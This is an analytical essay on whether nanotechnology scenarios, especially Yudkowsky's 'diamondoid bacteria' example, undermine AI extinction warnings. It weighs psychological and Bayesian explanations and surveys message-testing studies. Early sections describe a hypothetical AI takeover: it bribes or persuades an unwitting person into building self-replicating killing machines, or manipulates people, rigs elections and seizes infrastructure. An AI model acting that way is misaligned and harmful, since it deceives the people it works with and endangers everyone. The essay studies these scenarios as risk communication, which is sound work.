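# Do Nanotechnology Scenarios Damage the Credibility of AI Risk Warnings?

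## The charge against nanotechnology scenarios

Some people who warn that artificial intelligence could kill every human being illustrate the warning with microscopic machines that copy themselves. Critics answer that such stories sound like science fiction and make the rest of the warning sound like science fiction too. Much of the dispute turns on one passage from June 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, included it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the full range of human mental work.)

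In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to one of the many firms that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is behind the request to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny first factory, which builds better machines, and those build what he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They may clump together into miniature rockets or jets and ride the jet stream around the planet. They enter people's bloodstreams, hide there, and strike on a timer. Losing a conflict with such an AI, he wrote, looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second".

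He was writing for readers who already knew the basic arguments, and in the preamble he told everyone else to find a different introduction.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. People who worry about superintelligence often expect it soon after human-level AI. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later restatement of the case, opens with the claim that an AI able to do science and engineering would probably vastly outperform humans, either at once or very quickly. In the disputed passage, Yudkowsky writes "high cognitive power" instead of "superintelligence" because he thinks most people hear the latter as a matter of status, like having even more degrees than a professor, and don't see why that would be dangerous.

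A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. It need not hate anyone. Émile Torres, a philosopher and a critic of the people who make this argument, summarises it in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*: the AI would kill people because it could put their atoms to some other use. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, and estimates of it differ enormously. In the Canadian Journal of Bioethics in 2025, Torres set the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years beside Yudkowsky's, which is above 95 percent. (Ord was estimating existential catastrophe from AI, a wider category that includes extinction.)

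Nanotechnology in the ordinary sense includes much working science, such as carbon nanotubes and microscopes that image single atoms. Molecular nanotechnology is a narrower idea, and nobody has built it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, associates it with Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Open Philanthropy describes very small, mobile "assemblers" that would bond matter together piece by piece, but said its understanding of the concept was highly limited. In the AI scenarios, the assemblers also build more assemblers, so a beakerful could multiply into enough to cover the planet.

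Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbon molecules. Writers on molecular nanotechnology use the word more broadly, for any very strong, stiff, diamond-like material. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's own phrase for hypothetical self-copying machines made of such material, and chemists do not use it.

### What a lower-bound example is for

Yudkowsky calls the sequence his "lower-bound model" of how an AI would kill everyone. He presents it as the least that a sufficiently capable AI could do, not as a prediction. He uses it to support the more general claim that an AI with enough cognitive power and some way of affecting the world could soon acquire overwhelming abilities and stop depending on human industry.

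The logic is simple enough to write down. Suppose the AI can choose among many plans. Let *n* be the nanomachine plan, and let *D* measure how reliably a plan gets the AI what it wants. The AI picks the plan with the highest *D*, so

D(chosen plan) ≥ D(n).

The inequality holds even if the AI never uses nanotechnology, but it does require that *n* is among the plans available to the AI. Yudkowsky relies on physics to support this. He wrote that he chose nanotechnology because others had already analysed in some detail what looks physically attainable, and "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point". His standard reference for that analysis is Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*.

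So the example gives no bound to a listener who thinks such machines are impossible, and that listener needs another example. The general claim could still be true, since a different plan might work as well. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent, and thinks nanomachines would be the means in a fifth of those cases, should give the nanomachine story a 2 percent chance. If they learned that nanomachines cannot work, they might lower the 10 percent a little or leave it unchanged, depending on whether they think the AI would have found another means.

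Yudkowsky uses a similar stand-in elsewhere in the list. He thinks that whoever first builds a controllable AGI must use it for some act large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is having nanomachines burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He says he does not advocate this and calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power such an act would take. In both places he uses the example to indicate an amount of power, but stories are rarely used this way, and readers can easily take them literally. AI Impacts, a research group, quoted his line about everybody falling over dead and called it "a particularly dramatic picture" of the risk.

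### Four claims in one charge

The complaint predates the passage. In *For FAI* (2013), a doctoral student in computational materials science, posting as leplen on the forum LessWrong, asked whether molecular nanotechnology was a good way to introduce people to "friendly AI", the forum's term for AI that is safe and beneficial. The student doubted the physics, because moving individual atoms means overcoming large binding energies, and building things that way seemed about as practical as making Lego structures by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. But leplen had no strong opinion on whether the technology was possible, and regretted that the discussion kept returning to that instead of how the example came across to newcomers.

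The post contains four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Disbelief: listeners find the mechanism unbelievable. leplen wrote that seeing the physics swept under the rug "sets off every crackpot alarm I have".
2. Spillover: their disbelief carries over to the main claim, or to the person making it. leplen thought the example "harms the credibility of AI researchers" and was nervous about showing the literature to colleagues.
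3. Audience: this happens with the people whose opinion matters. For leplen these were physicists and others who notice when an explanation skips a step. In the later dispute they are the public, lawmakers and scientists generally.
4. Alternatives: another example, or none, would cost less. leplen was already convinced that an AI could take control by "less magical means", such as manipulating people and rigging elections.

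If disbelief in a nanotechnology scenario never makes people doubt the broader warning about AI risk, it does the warning no harm. If it raises doubt only among people with no influence on the outcome, advocates can accept that. And if every alternative example raises as much doubt, the problem is the subject itself, and changing the example will not help.

Yudkowsky replied to leplen by citing *Nanosystems* and saying that all of this had already been discussed. leplen answered that a point settled for Yudkowsky was not settled for his audience. Yudkowsky then allowed that nanotechnology might be bad publicity, but said he would treat leplen's reaction as an observation of one reader, not as an argument. That is reasonable, and it also concedes that the charge has to be tested by observing enough listeners, because it is a claim about how listeners respond.

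### Four kinds of example

Advocates have four broad options when someone asks how an AI would kill everyone. They differ in what the listener has to accept.

| Kind of example | What the speaker describes | What the listener has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | An AI has self-copying machines built, which spread and kill | A technology that nobody has built, and an AI able to invent it |
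| Pathogens | An AI designs one or more diseases and gets people to make and release them | That an engineered disease could do far worse than natural ones |
| Infrastructure | An AI seizes or disables power, water or communications | That the damage would grow from disaster to extinction |
| No stated mechanism | The speaker asserts the risk, or argues that a far more capable opponent wins somehow | The speaker's authority, or the general argument |

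Examples of the last two are easy to find. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and described the worry as centring on a power-seeking AI that takes control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole. They also describe the 2023 CAIS statement, in which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, asked the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is one sentence long and includes no explanation of how AI would kill people.

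The four are not interchangeable as arguments. AI Impacts pointed out that if everybody in something like today's society suddenly fell over dead, the AI would probably doom itself as well. People run the power stations it would need. Yudkowsky's nanomachines avoid this problem because the technology that kills people could also build whatever the AI needs, which a virus cannot do. An advocate who replaces nanomachines with a virus may gain a more familiar story but then have to explain separately how the AI keeps its electricity.

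### What would confirm or refute each claim

Disbelief is the easiest to test. A polling firm could give a thousand people a neutral summary of Yudkowsky's sequence and another thousand a summary in which the AI uses an engineered virus, then ask both groups whether a superintelligence that wanted to do this could. If far fewer people say yes to the nanomachine version, the claim is right. If the two groups reject their stories at similar rates, people probably doubt that an AI could be so capable, rather than doubting nanotechnology in particular.

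A test for spillover has to measure whether a nanotechnology scenario changes how readers judge the writer's other claims, not whether they believe the scenario. Two groups could read the same article on extinction risk, with an extra paragraph about nanomachines in one group's copy. Everyone would then rate the chance of extinction and how much they would trust the writer on another subject, such as AI and cybercrime. Lower ratings from the group that read the extra paragraph would confirm the claim, while equal ratings would refute it, even if readers laughed at the paragraph.

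Individual testimony is weaker evidence here than it looks. leplen disbelieved the mechanism but still accepted the main claim, because reading Yudkowsky's earlier essays had built up goodwill. The statement that leplen would otherwise have dismissed the whole movement as "soft science fiction" is a guess, though perhaps a good one. Critics can evidently use the subject against Yudkowsky. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an article on the book he wrote with his colleague Nate Soares, brings up his old prediction that nanotechnology would emerge and kill everyone by 2010. But the article's title suggests that this critic would have distrusted him anyway.

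Nanotechnology scenarios may also damage the credibility of people who never mentioned nanomachines. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no central unifying argument. They were answering critics of their company, Mechanize, so they had a reason to frame the field this way. Still, anyone who shares their view could hold Yudkowsky's examples against every other speaker in the field. An experiment could test for this by asking readers of the nanomachine paragraph how much they trust a different advocate.

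Reports from legislative committee aides could test the claim about audiences. If aides say they turned an advocacy group away because a colleague had shown them the nanomachine passage, that supports the charge where lawmakers are concerned. If they never saw the passage, or saw it and held the meeting anyway, the charge fails for lawmakers, even if the passage put off every physicist on LessWrong. Bareis and colleagues give some reason to expect harm, since they argue that a scenario's plausibility helps determine whether politicians pay attention to it. But they also complain that scenarios that may sound like the plots of science-fiction blockbusters increasingly shape policy discussions. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the CAIS warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023, but that warning described no mechanism,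 so her speech doesn't show how she would have responded to a warning about nanomachines.

Testing the claim about alternatives, the one people most often assume, requires comparing examples. An advocacy group could tell the nanomachine story in half of its briefings, chosen at random, and in the other half tell the virus story or give no mechanism. The claim is right if listeners in the second half believe the warning more and trust the speakers at least as much. It is wrong if they object just as often on new grounds, for instance that no disease kills everybody, or if they ask how an AI would do it and leave unconvinced when they get no answer.

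Such a trial should record what listeners think the danger is, as well as whether they believe in it. One commenter on leplen's post objected that an AI which rigs elections is a human supervillain in disguise. The commenter argued that very few possible AIs would care about people except as raw material, and that manipulating people seems the easy route to us because human minds specialise in it. If so, an example that listeners accept more readily could give them a wrong idea of the danger. leplen answered that people control a large share of the resources a young AI would want, so it would have reason to deal with them whatever its final goal.

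## Why an unfamiliar mechanism might lower trust

If listeners trust a speaker less after hearing about nanomachines, the remedy depends on the cause. They may balk at anything strange, in which case a more familiar example would do better. They may be missing some steps of the argument, and then the same example could work with a longer explanation. If they turn away from talk of their own deaths, no choice of example will help much. Psychologists, philosophers and some of the advocates have proposed explanations of each kind. Other well-known research suggests that a nanotechnology scenario could instead add to a warning's credibility, because people sometimes find a detailed story more believable than the bare claim it illustrates.

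### Judging a claim by how strange it sounds

Yudkowsky himself described one of these explanations fifteen years before he published the diamondoid passage. His 2007 essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* starts from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. The absurdity heuristic is the same habit in reverse, where people think an event is less likely the less it resembles what usually happens. His examples include water flowing upward, machines thinking and an egg unscrambling itself. Diamond-like machines that build copies of themselves out of air would be another example.

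Dismissing claims that sound absurd is usually a good habit. LessWrong's wiki page *Absurdity Heuristic* calls it useful "epistemic hygiene" for detecting nonsense. A lawmaker's aide who investigated every strange claim in the inbox would have no time for other work.

Yudkowsky also described three cases in which the habit of dismissing claims that sound absurd misleads people. The first is when they know the underlying laws and could calculate the answer. Most things fall, but anyone who knows why can work out that a helium balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation. The second is when they ignore good abstract evidence, such as a body of studies, because the conclusion sounds wrong. The third is when a subject's surface appearance keeps changing, which he thinks is usually true of the future over fifty years. In 1913, for example, Lee de Forest was accused of fraud after he told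 investors that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic.

If Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems* are right, they should outweigh how strange the machines sound. LessWrong's wiki page similarly says that people can sometimes prove a lower bound on what future technology will be able to do, and so show that something absurd-sounding is possible. But a legislator can't check Drexler's chemistry, so the strangeness is nearly all the evidence they have. leplen's objection rested instead on the physics of moving atoms, so describing the same machine in more familiar terms would not answer it.

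Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that over the last few centuries people who cried "Absurd!" at predictions did worse than they would have done by saying "I don't know". A commenter replied that he was looking only at absurd-sounding things that had happened and leaving out those that never did. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who answers "I don't know" to a yes-or-no question gives 50 percent and gets a penalty of 0.69 every time. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding prediction 1 percent gets a penalty of 4.6 when one comes true and 0.01 when it doesn't, so they do worse than "I don't know" only if more than about 15 percent come true. For someone who gives them one chance in a million, the threshold is about 5 percent. Yudkowsky doesn't count how many came true, so his claim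 is unproven, but these penalties are a reason why a listener should treat strangeness as grounds for doubt and be slow to treat it as proof that a prediction is false.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also suspected that people react most strongly to absurdity when it suggests that a plan will fail or that someone is cheating them. It is odd to say that you saw a little blue man in the street, but alarming to say that he will bring a pot of gold to anyone who hands over their wallet. Advocates usually want something from their listeners, such as a law, a treaty or a donation. If Yudkowsky is right, a nanomachine story will do more harm in a fundraising appeal than in a novel or a philosophy seminar.

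In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers how people who can't check the details of a claim can avoid dismissing something true. His example is a man who rejects evolution without further thought because he knows monkeys can't turn into humans. One solution is to stop questioning a claim once the answer seems obvious to you, and rely on other people to challenge you. Alexander calls this "A coward's way out". Most people probably do it, though, so the public's reaction to a strange mechanism will depend a good deal on whether scientists seem to accept it.

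### Too many steps at once

A listener can also reject a claim because the speaker left out the reasons for it. LessWrong's wiki page *Inferential Distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts that one person has to share before another can follow the point. Yudkowsky introduced the idea in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), arguing that people habitually underestimate this number. He traced the error to life in bands of at most 200 hunter-gatherers, who had no writing and shared nearly all their background knowledge. There, he wrote, anyone who said something with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot. He argued that when a modern speaker makes a statement without first justifying it, "the audience just thinks you're crazy".

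He offers no experiment to support the evolutionary story, but the prediction doesn't depend on that story. To accept the nanomachine sequence, a listener has to believe that an AI could far outdo human engineers and would have some reason to kill people. The listener also has to believe that someone could build machines molecule by molecule, that the machines could live on sunlight and air, and that the first of them could come from proteins ordered by email. An advocate who uses a virus as the example still has to explain the AI's abilities and motives, but most people already know what a virus is.

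If this theory is right, people should lose less trust as the speaker explains more, so the passage should do badly in a thirty-second clip and much better at the end of an hour's conversation. A researcher could test this by giving some people the passage alone and others the passage after a long introduction. The theory also suggests that leaving out the mechanism would not prevent the loss of trust, because a speaker who says only that a superintelligence would win somehow leaves newcomers to work out every intermediate step themselves.

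According to the essay, speakers lose their audience when they treat an argument as decisive that listeners find merely interesting, or when they hint at special knowledge that listeners lack, which listeners will take as condescension. Yudkowsky's 2013 reply to leplen came close to doing both. Some advocates have taken the idea into politics, and one account of briefing more than 70 lawmakers links to the essay.

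### Believing it without feeling it

Both of these theories are about listeners who reject the warning, but Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked at Open Philanthropy, described in 2023 how he had accepted the argument for years without feeling worried. When he first heard about the risk in 2013, from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*, but he later read the arguments and found them strong enough to take seriously. He pictured charred cities when he thought of nuclear war, and sores and body bags when he thought of engineered disease. When he thought of AI, he got as far as nano-bots, which he "wasn't good at imagining". He once asked a colleague at the institute how to picture an AI killing them, and the colleague said "whirling knives". He lists diamondoid bacteria among the images that gave the subject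 its "unreality".

At first Carlsmith thought this counted against the argument, since gut feeling can pick up errors that reasoning misses. He now gives it less weight. Soldiers who know that trenches are unpleasant are still shocked by them, and people who know that they will die are still shocked by a terminal diagnosis. He had expected language models to improve quickly but was still surprised when he used the new ones, so his feelings had evidently lagged behind his beliefs. He quotes Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, who says that abstraction is a fact about your mind, not the world.

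The feeling of unreality had also affected his numbers. His report put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives a chance of about 8 percent that such systems, once built, would lead to catastrophe. He soon decided this was too low, because he expected to be far more frightened than that figure implied when he actually faced a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion.

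This is one man's account of himself, but it suggests a problem that asking people about trust wouldn't reveal. A listener could believe the speaker, accept that nanomachines are possible, and still do nothing because the danger never feels real. Pathogens and power cuts should feel more real, since people can picture them. Carlsmith also warns that when the future is very different from the present, any sufficiently concrete picture of it will be wrong in its details. A specific story that makes the danger feel real will therefore probably not happen as told.

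He also objects that such stories are hard to check. In the version he parodies, everything looks fine until nanobots emerge from the bloodstream. Someone who tells this story can count any early sign of trouble as confirmation without counting the absence of signs as evidence against it. Listeners who notice this have reason to be suspicious whatever they think of the chemistry, and the same objection would apply to a virus that spread silently.

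### Thoughts of death, and things nobody has lived through

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain why years of prominent warnings about extinction had not led the public to demand regulation. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. The paper draws on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people anxious, and people defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Listeners in this state play down the message, avoid it or reject it. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, to catch people's attention and then drive most of them away. They suggest that AI safety advocates are unusual in being able to think about such a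 message and stay effective.

This explanation doesn't depend on nanomachines. It predicts that people will resist any warning of extinction, and perhaps resist warnings of a plague most, because death from disease is easier to imagine than death from nanomachines. The theory also has problems. In one of its classic experiments, people who had just written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised their country over one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated the experiment in many laboratories, some of them advised by the original researchers, and failed to reproduce the result.

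Trippenbach and colleagues also point to the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they connect it with themselves. This effect matters for nanomachines because, they note, nothing in human experience resembles swarms of them taking a person apart at the molecular level. Films such as *The Terminator* give people something to compare with an AI takeover, but they also make it seem a matter for superheroes. Trippenbach and colleagues consider nuclear war as a possible counterexample, since the television film *The Day After* moved public opinion in 1983. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions had lived through the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a pandemic should be an effective example for anyone who remembers 2020.

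The self-reference effect, as psychologists define it, concerns memory, and it doesn't show that people disbelieve whatever they can't relate to themselves. People remember and believe many things that have nothing to do with them, including that black holes exist. The paper's message test, in which existential risk came last of six themes, doesn't show this either, because it compared topics rather than ways AI might kill people.

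Trippenbach and colleagues name another obstacle, exponential growth bias, which is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps doubling. They apply it to AI systems that improve themselves, but it fits self-copying machines at least as well. One gram of machines that doubled every day would weigh about a billion tonnes after fifty days, if the raw material held out. A listener who guesses a few truckloads will think the speaker has exaggerated wildly. Disease outbreaks also grow by doubling, but most people have now seen a graph of that.

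### What a careful listener would conclude

A listener who loses trust may be reasoning correctly, although all of these explanations treat this as a flaw. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed how someone who follows the rules of probability should respond to a source of unknown reliability. In their model, a reliable speaker asserts a claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable speaker asserts it at some fixed rate, say 10 percent of the time, whether or not it is true.

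Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and gives the speaker's claim a 1 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that a reliable speaker makes the claim whenever it is true and never when it is false, while an unreliable speaker makes it 10 percent of the time, whether or not it is true. In 1,000 such situations, the speaker is reliable in 500 and makes the claim in 5 of them. The speaker is unreliable in the other 500 and makes the claim in 50 of them. Only 5 of the 55 claims come from a reliable speaker, so the listener's trust in the speaker falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Those 5 claims are true, as is half a claim, on average, among the other 50. The probability that the claim is true therefore rises from 1 percent to 5.5 out of 55, or 10 percent.

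In general, let *h* be the listener's starting probability for the claim, *r* the starting trust in the speaker, and *a* the rate at which unreliable speakers make the claim. Then

trust afterwards = *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

belief afterwards = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)).

The table starts from *r* = 50 percent and *a* = 10 percent. Its last column covers a second, unrelated claim by the same speaker, such as that AI will make cybercrime much worse. The listener thinks that claim is 30 percent likely before the speaker makes it.

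| Belief in the first claim before hearing it | Belief in it afterwards | Trust in the speaker afterwards | Belief in the second claim after hearing it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 46% |
| 10% | 55% | 50% | 82.5% |
| 30% | 82.5% | 75% | 93% |

The listener who starts at 1 percent ends up thinking nanomachines are ten times more likely than before and the speaker is much less reliable. So an advocate can persuade people a little and lose credibility with the same sentence. The last column shows how this affects the speaker's warning about cybercrime. That warning is no less true, but it now moves the listener to 46 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for a listener who heard only that warning.

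Trust rises when *h*, the rate at which reliable speakers would make the claim, is greater than *a*, the rate at which unreliable speakers would. It falls when *h* is smaller and stays the same when the two are equal, whatever the starting level of trust. People who already thought molecular nanotechnology fairly plausible therefore trust the speaker more after hearing the example, while sceptics trust the speaker less. This may be what critics mean when they call the example a gullibility filter. The rate *a* also varies with the claim. Unreliable people have announced the end of the world many times, so a listener who remembers this will set a high bar for any claim about extinction, whether or not it involves nanomachines.

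Advocates care most about the effect on the main claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and a 5 percent chance that nanomachines would be the means if it did. If the speaker makes only the general claim, the listener's belief in it rises to 73 percent and trust in the speaker to 67 percent. If the speaker adds that nanomachines will do it, trust falls back to 50 percent and belief in extinction to 60 percent. If the speaker instead names a pathogen, which the listener thinks would be the means in a quarter of cases, trust rises to 83 percent and belief in extinction to 87 percent. Real listeners would move less than this, because no real speaker is infallible, but the same rule applies. A detail helps if the listener thinks it would be more likely to be true, given the main claim, than an unreliable speaker would be to mention it.

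The effect on trust therefore depends largely on what the listener thinks the speaker claimed. A listener might think there is a 15 percent chance that a superintelligence *could* build such machines and a 1 percent chance that it *will* kill people with them. Hearing the first claim would raise their trust in the speaker from 50 to 60 percent, while hearing the second would lower it to 9 percent. A reader who takes Yudkowsky's lower-bound example as a prediction will trust him less because of a claim he didn't make.

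An unfamiliar claim does less damage when the listener already trusts the speaker. If trust starts at 95 percent, a claim the listener had thought 1 percent likely lowers trust to about 66 percent and raises belief in the claim to about the same level. This resembles the case of leplen, who disliked the nanotechnology but had read enough of Yudkowsky's earlier essays to keep listening. Independent agreement also helps. If two speakers who have never compared notes make the same 1 percent claim, the listener should believe it at 55 percent and trust each of them at 50 percent, because two unreliable people would rarely come up with the same strange story. Advocates who repeat a scenario they read in Yudkowsky are not independent, so listeners who know where it came from should give the repetition little weight.

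The model probably overstates spillover, because it assigns each speaker one level of reliability for every subject. Most people would accept that someone could be wrong about chemistry and right about software. People disagree about how much a speaker's errors on one subject should count on another, including in Yudkowsky's case. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about how much weight others should give his estimates. Its author later wrote that, in a rewrite, the post's general conclusion about deferring to him would need a fuller argument or would have to go.

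### When detail makes a claim more believable

In the source model, an unlikely detail always lowers trust in the speaker. But experiments on human judgement have often found that details make a claim seem more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

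This breaks a basic rule of probability, that two things can't be more likely together than either is alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes the conjunction effect, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it. People put the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent, but put the probability of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. In the best-known problem, 85 percent of 142 students judged that Linda, described as a politically active philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

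Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is related to their simulation heuristic, the idea that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it happening. Few of the analysts could think offhand why the superpowers would break off relations, and the invasion of Poland gave them a reason. An advocate who says only that AI might kill everyone similarly leaves listeners with little idea of how it would happen. On this theory, even a nanomachine story could raise the probability that people give to extinction, because it gives them a sequence of events to imagine.

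Imagining an event makes it seem likelier only if people can picture how it would happen. Steven Sherman and colleagues showed this in 1985 with an invented disease. Students who imagined catching it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to get it than students who only read the description. Students who tried to imagine vague and unfamiliar symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to get it than those who only read the description. If that result carries over, asking people to picture an engineered virus would make extinction seem likelier, and asking them to picture diamondoid bacteria could make it seem less likely than if the speaker had named no mechanism. Carlsmith's trouble with nano-bots fits the second prediction.

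Some of the conjunction effect may not be an error. Hartmann and Wouter Meijs argued in 2012 that listeners can sometimes reasonably find a fuller report more probable than a shorter one, because its details affect how much they trust the source. In the pathogen example, a listener who hears the general claim and the pathogen detail should give the detailed story a probability of 84 percent, while another who hears only the general claim should give that claim 73 percent. Neither breaks a rule of probability, since they have heard different testimony. The argument applies better to advocates' speeches than to Tversky and Kahneman's questionnaires, which asked about events that nobody had asserted.

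*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, discusses the errors people make when thinking about global risks.

### Predictions for each kind of example

Most of the theories predict that a pathogen scenario should damage a speaker's credibility less than a nanomachine scenario, so an experiment that found this would not show which of them was right. Terror management theory is an exception, since it gives little reason to expect that replacing nanomachines with a pathogen will help. The theories disagree about a speaker who names no mechanism. If listeners mainly react to strange details, this speaker should seem credible, but if they need a sequence of events they can imagine, the same speaker should seem less so.

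| Theory | Nanotechnology | Pathogens | Infrastructure | No stated mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurdity heuristic | Listeners reject it as strange | Less resistance | Least resistance, since power cuts are ordinary | Resistance only if extinction itself sounds absurd |
| Inferential distance | Large loss of trust, which shrinks with explanation | Smaller loss | Small loss until the speaker gets from power cuts to extinction | Large loss among newcomers, who miss every step |
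| Unreality | Some belief, little worry | More worry | More worry | Some belief, little worry |
| Terror management | Listeners avoid the subject | The same, perhaps more strongly | Less avoidance if the story stops short of mass death | Avoidance if the speaker says that everyone will die |
| Self-reference | Weak response | Strong response from people who remember a pandemic | Fairly strong response | Weak response |
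| Source of unknown reliability | Trust falls if the listener thinks it an unlikely means | Trust rises if the listener thinks it a likely means | Depends on whether the listener thinks that power cuts could kill everyone | Trust depends on the main claim alone |
| Simulation and conjunction | Extinction seems likelier to those who can picture the machines, less likely to others | Extinction seems likelier | Disaster seems likelier, extinction perhaps not | Extinction gets no lift |

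## Experiments on messages about AI extinction

Since 2023, more than 14,000 people have taken part in studies of warnings about AI catastrophe. No published experiment appears to have tested the same warning with different ways AI could kill people, so nobody can yet directly compare the effect of mentioning nanomachines with that of mentioning a virus. The studies do show how people respond to extinction warnings in general, and several of the theories about trust make predictions about those responses.

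A warning can leave readers no more convinced that AI could kill everyone, convince them without leading them to act, or make them trust the writer less. Critics of nanotechnology scenarios mostly allege a loss of trust, which researchers have measured least of the three outcomes.

### Do warnings persuade?

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, tested news articles and videos about AI risk. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through the paid research site Prolific and divided them among ten surveys. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading or watching an item. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Participants also ranked the events that could cause extinction. Afterwards an average of 40 percent ranked AI higher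 than before or named it for the first time, with a range of 26 to 64 percent depending on the item.

These figures probably overstate the effect. The study had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question before and after a warning can guess which way the researchers expect them to move. The researchers also treated a lower estimate as no effect when they counted how many people an item had influenced, so any random upward drift in answers would count as influence, with no downward drift to offset it.

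AI Impacts saw how much answers drift when it polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated again. AI Impacts introduced all eleven as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, but one was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated the decoy third most compelling, and two of the real arguments did less than the decoy to raise people's estimates.

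In the largest round, roughly 100 people (20 percent) raised their estimate after reading the arguments, 75 (15 percent) lowered it, and the rest kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24 percent. If the arguments had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large between the number of people raising and lowering their estimates about one time in fifteen. In a small early round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. An advocate who speaks to a lawmaker just before an opponent does may face a situation closer to the early round.

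Arguments about people using powerful tools badly raised estimates of the risk most, followed by arguments about AI as a new and competing agent. The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader pointed out that it implied experts put the risk at around 5 percent, below what many respondents already thought. This ranking is not reliable, because only about 45 people read each argument in the main round and AI Impacts presented the exercise as a casual poll without careful analysis.

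*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which consisted of three online studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the New York Times. One group saw five items about catastrophe from AI, a second saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw none.

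People who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability of causing a catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 points in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. The third study also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the difference was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. A handful of alarming headlines therefore raised ratings by a small amount, between 3 and 7 percent of the scale, among people who had been told nothing else about the subject that day.

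Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second study, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of statistical significance after correction, and the third study did not reproduce it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts this as evidence about individuals but adds that it does not show whether talk of extinction draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

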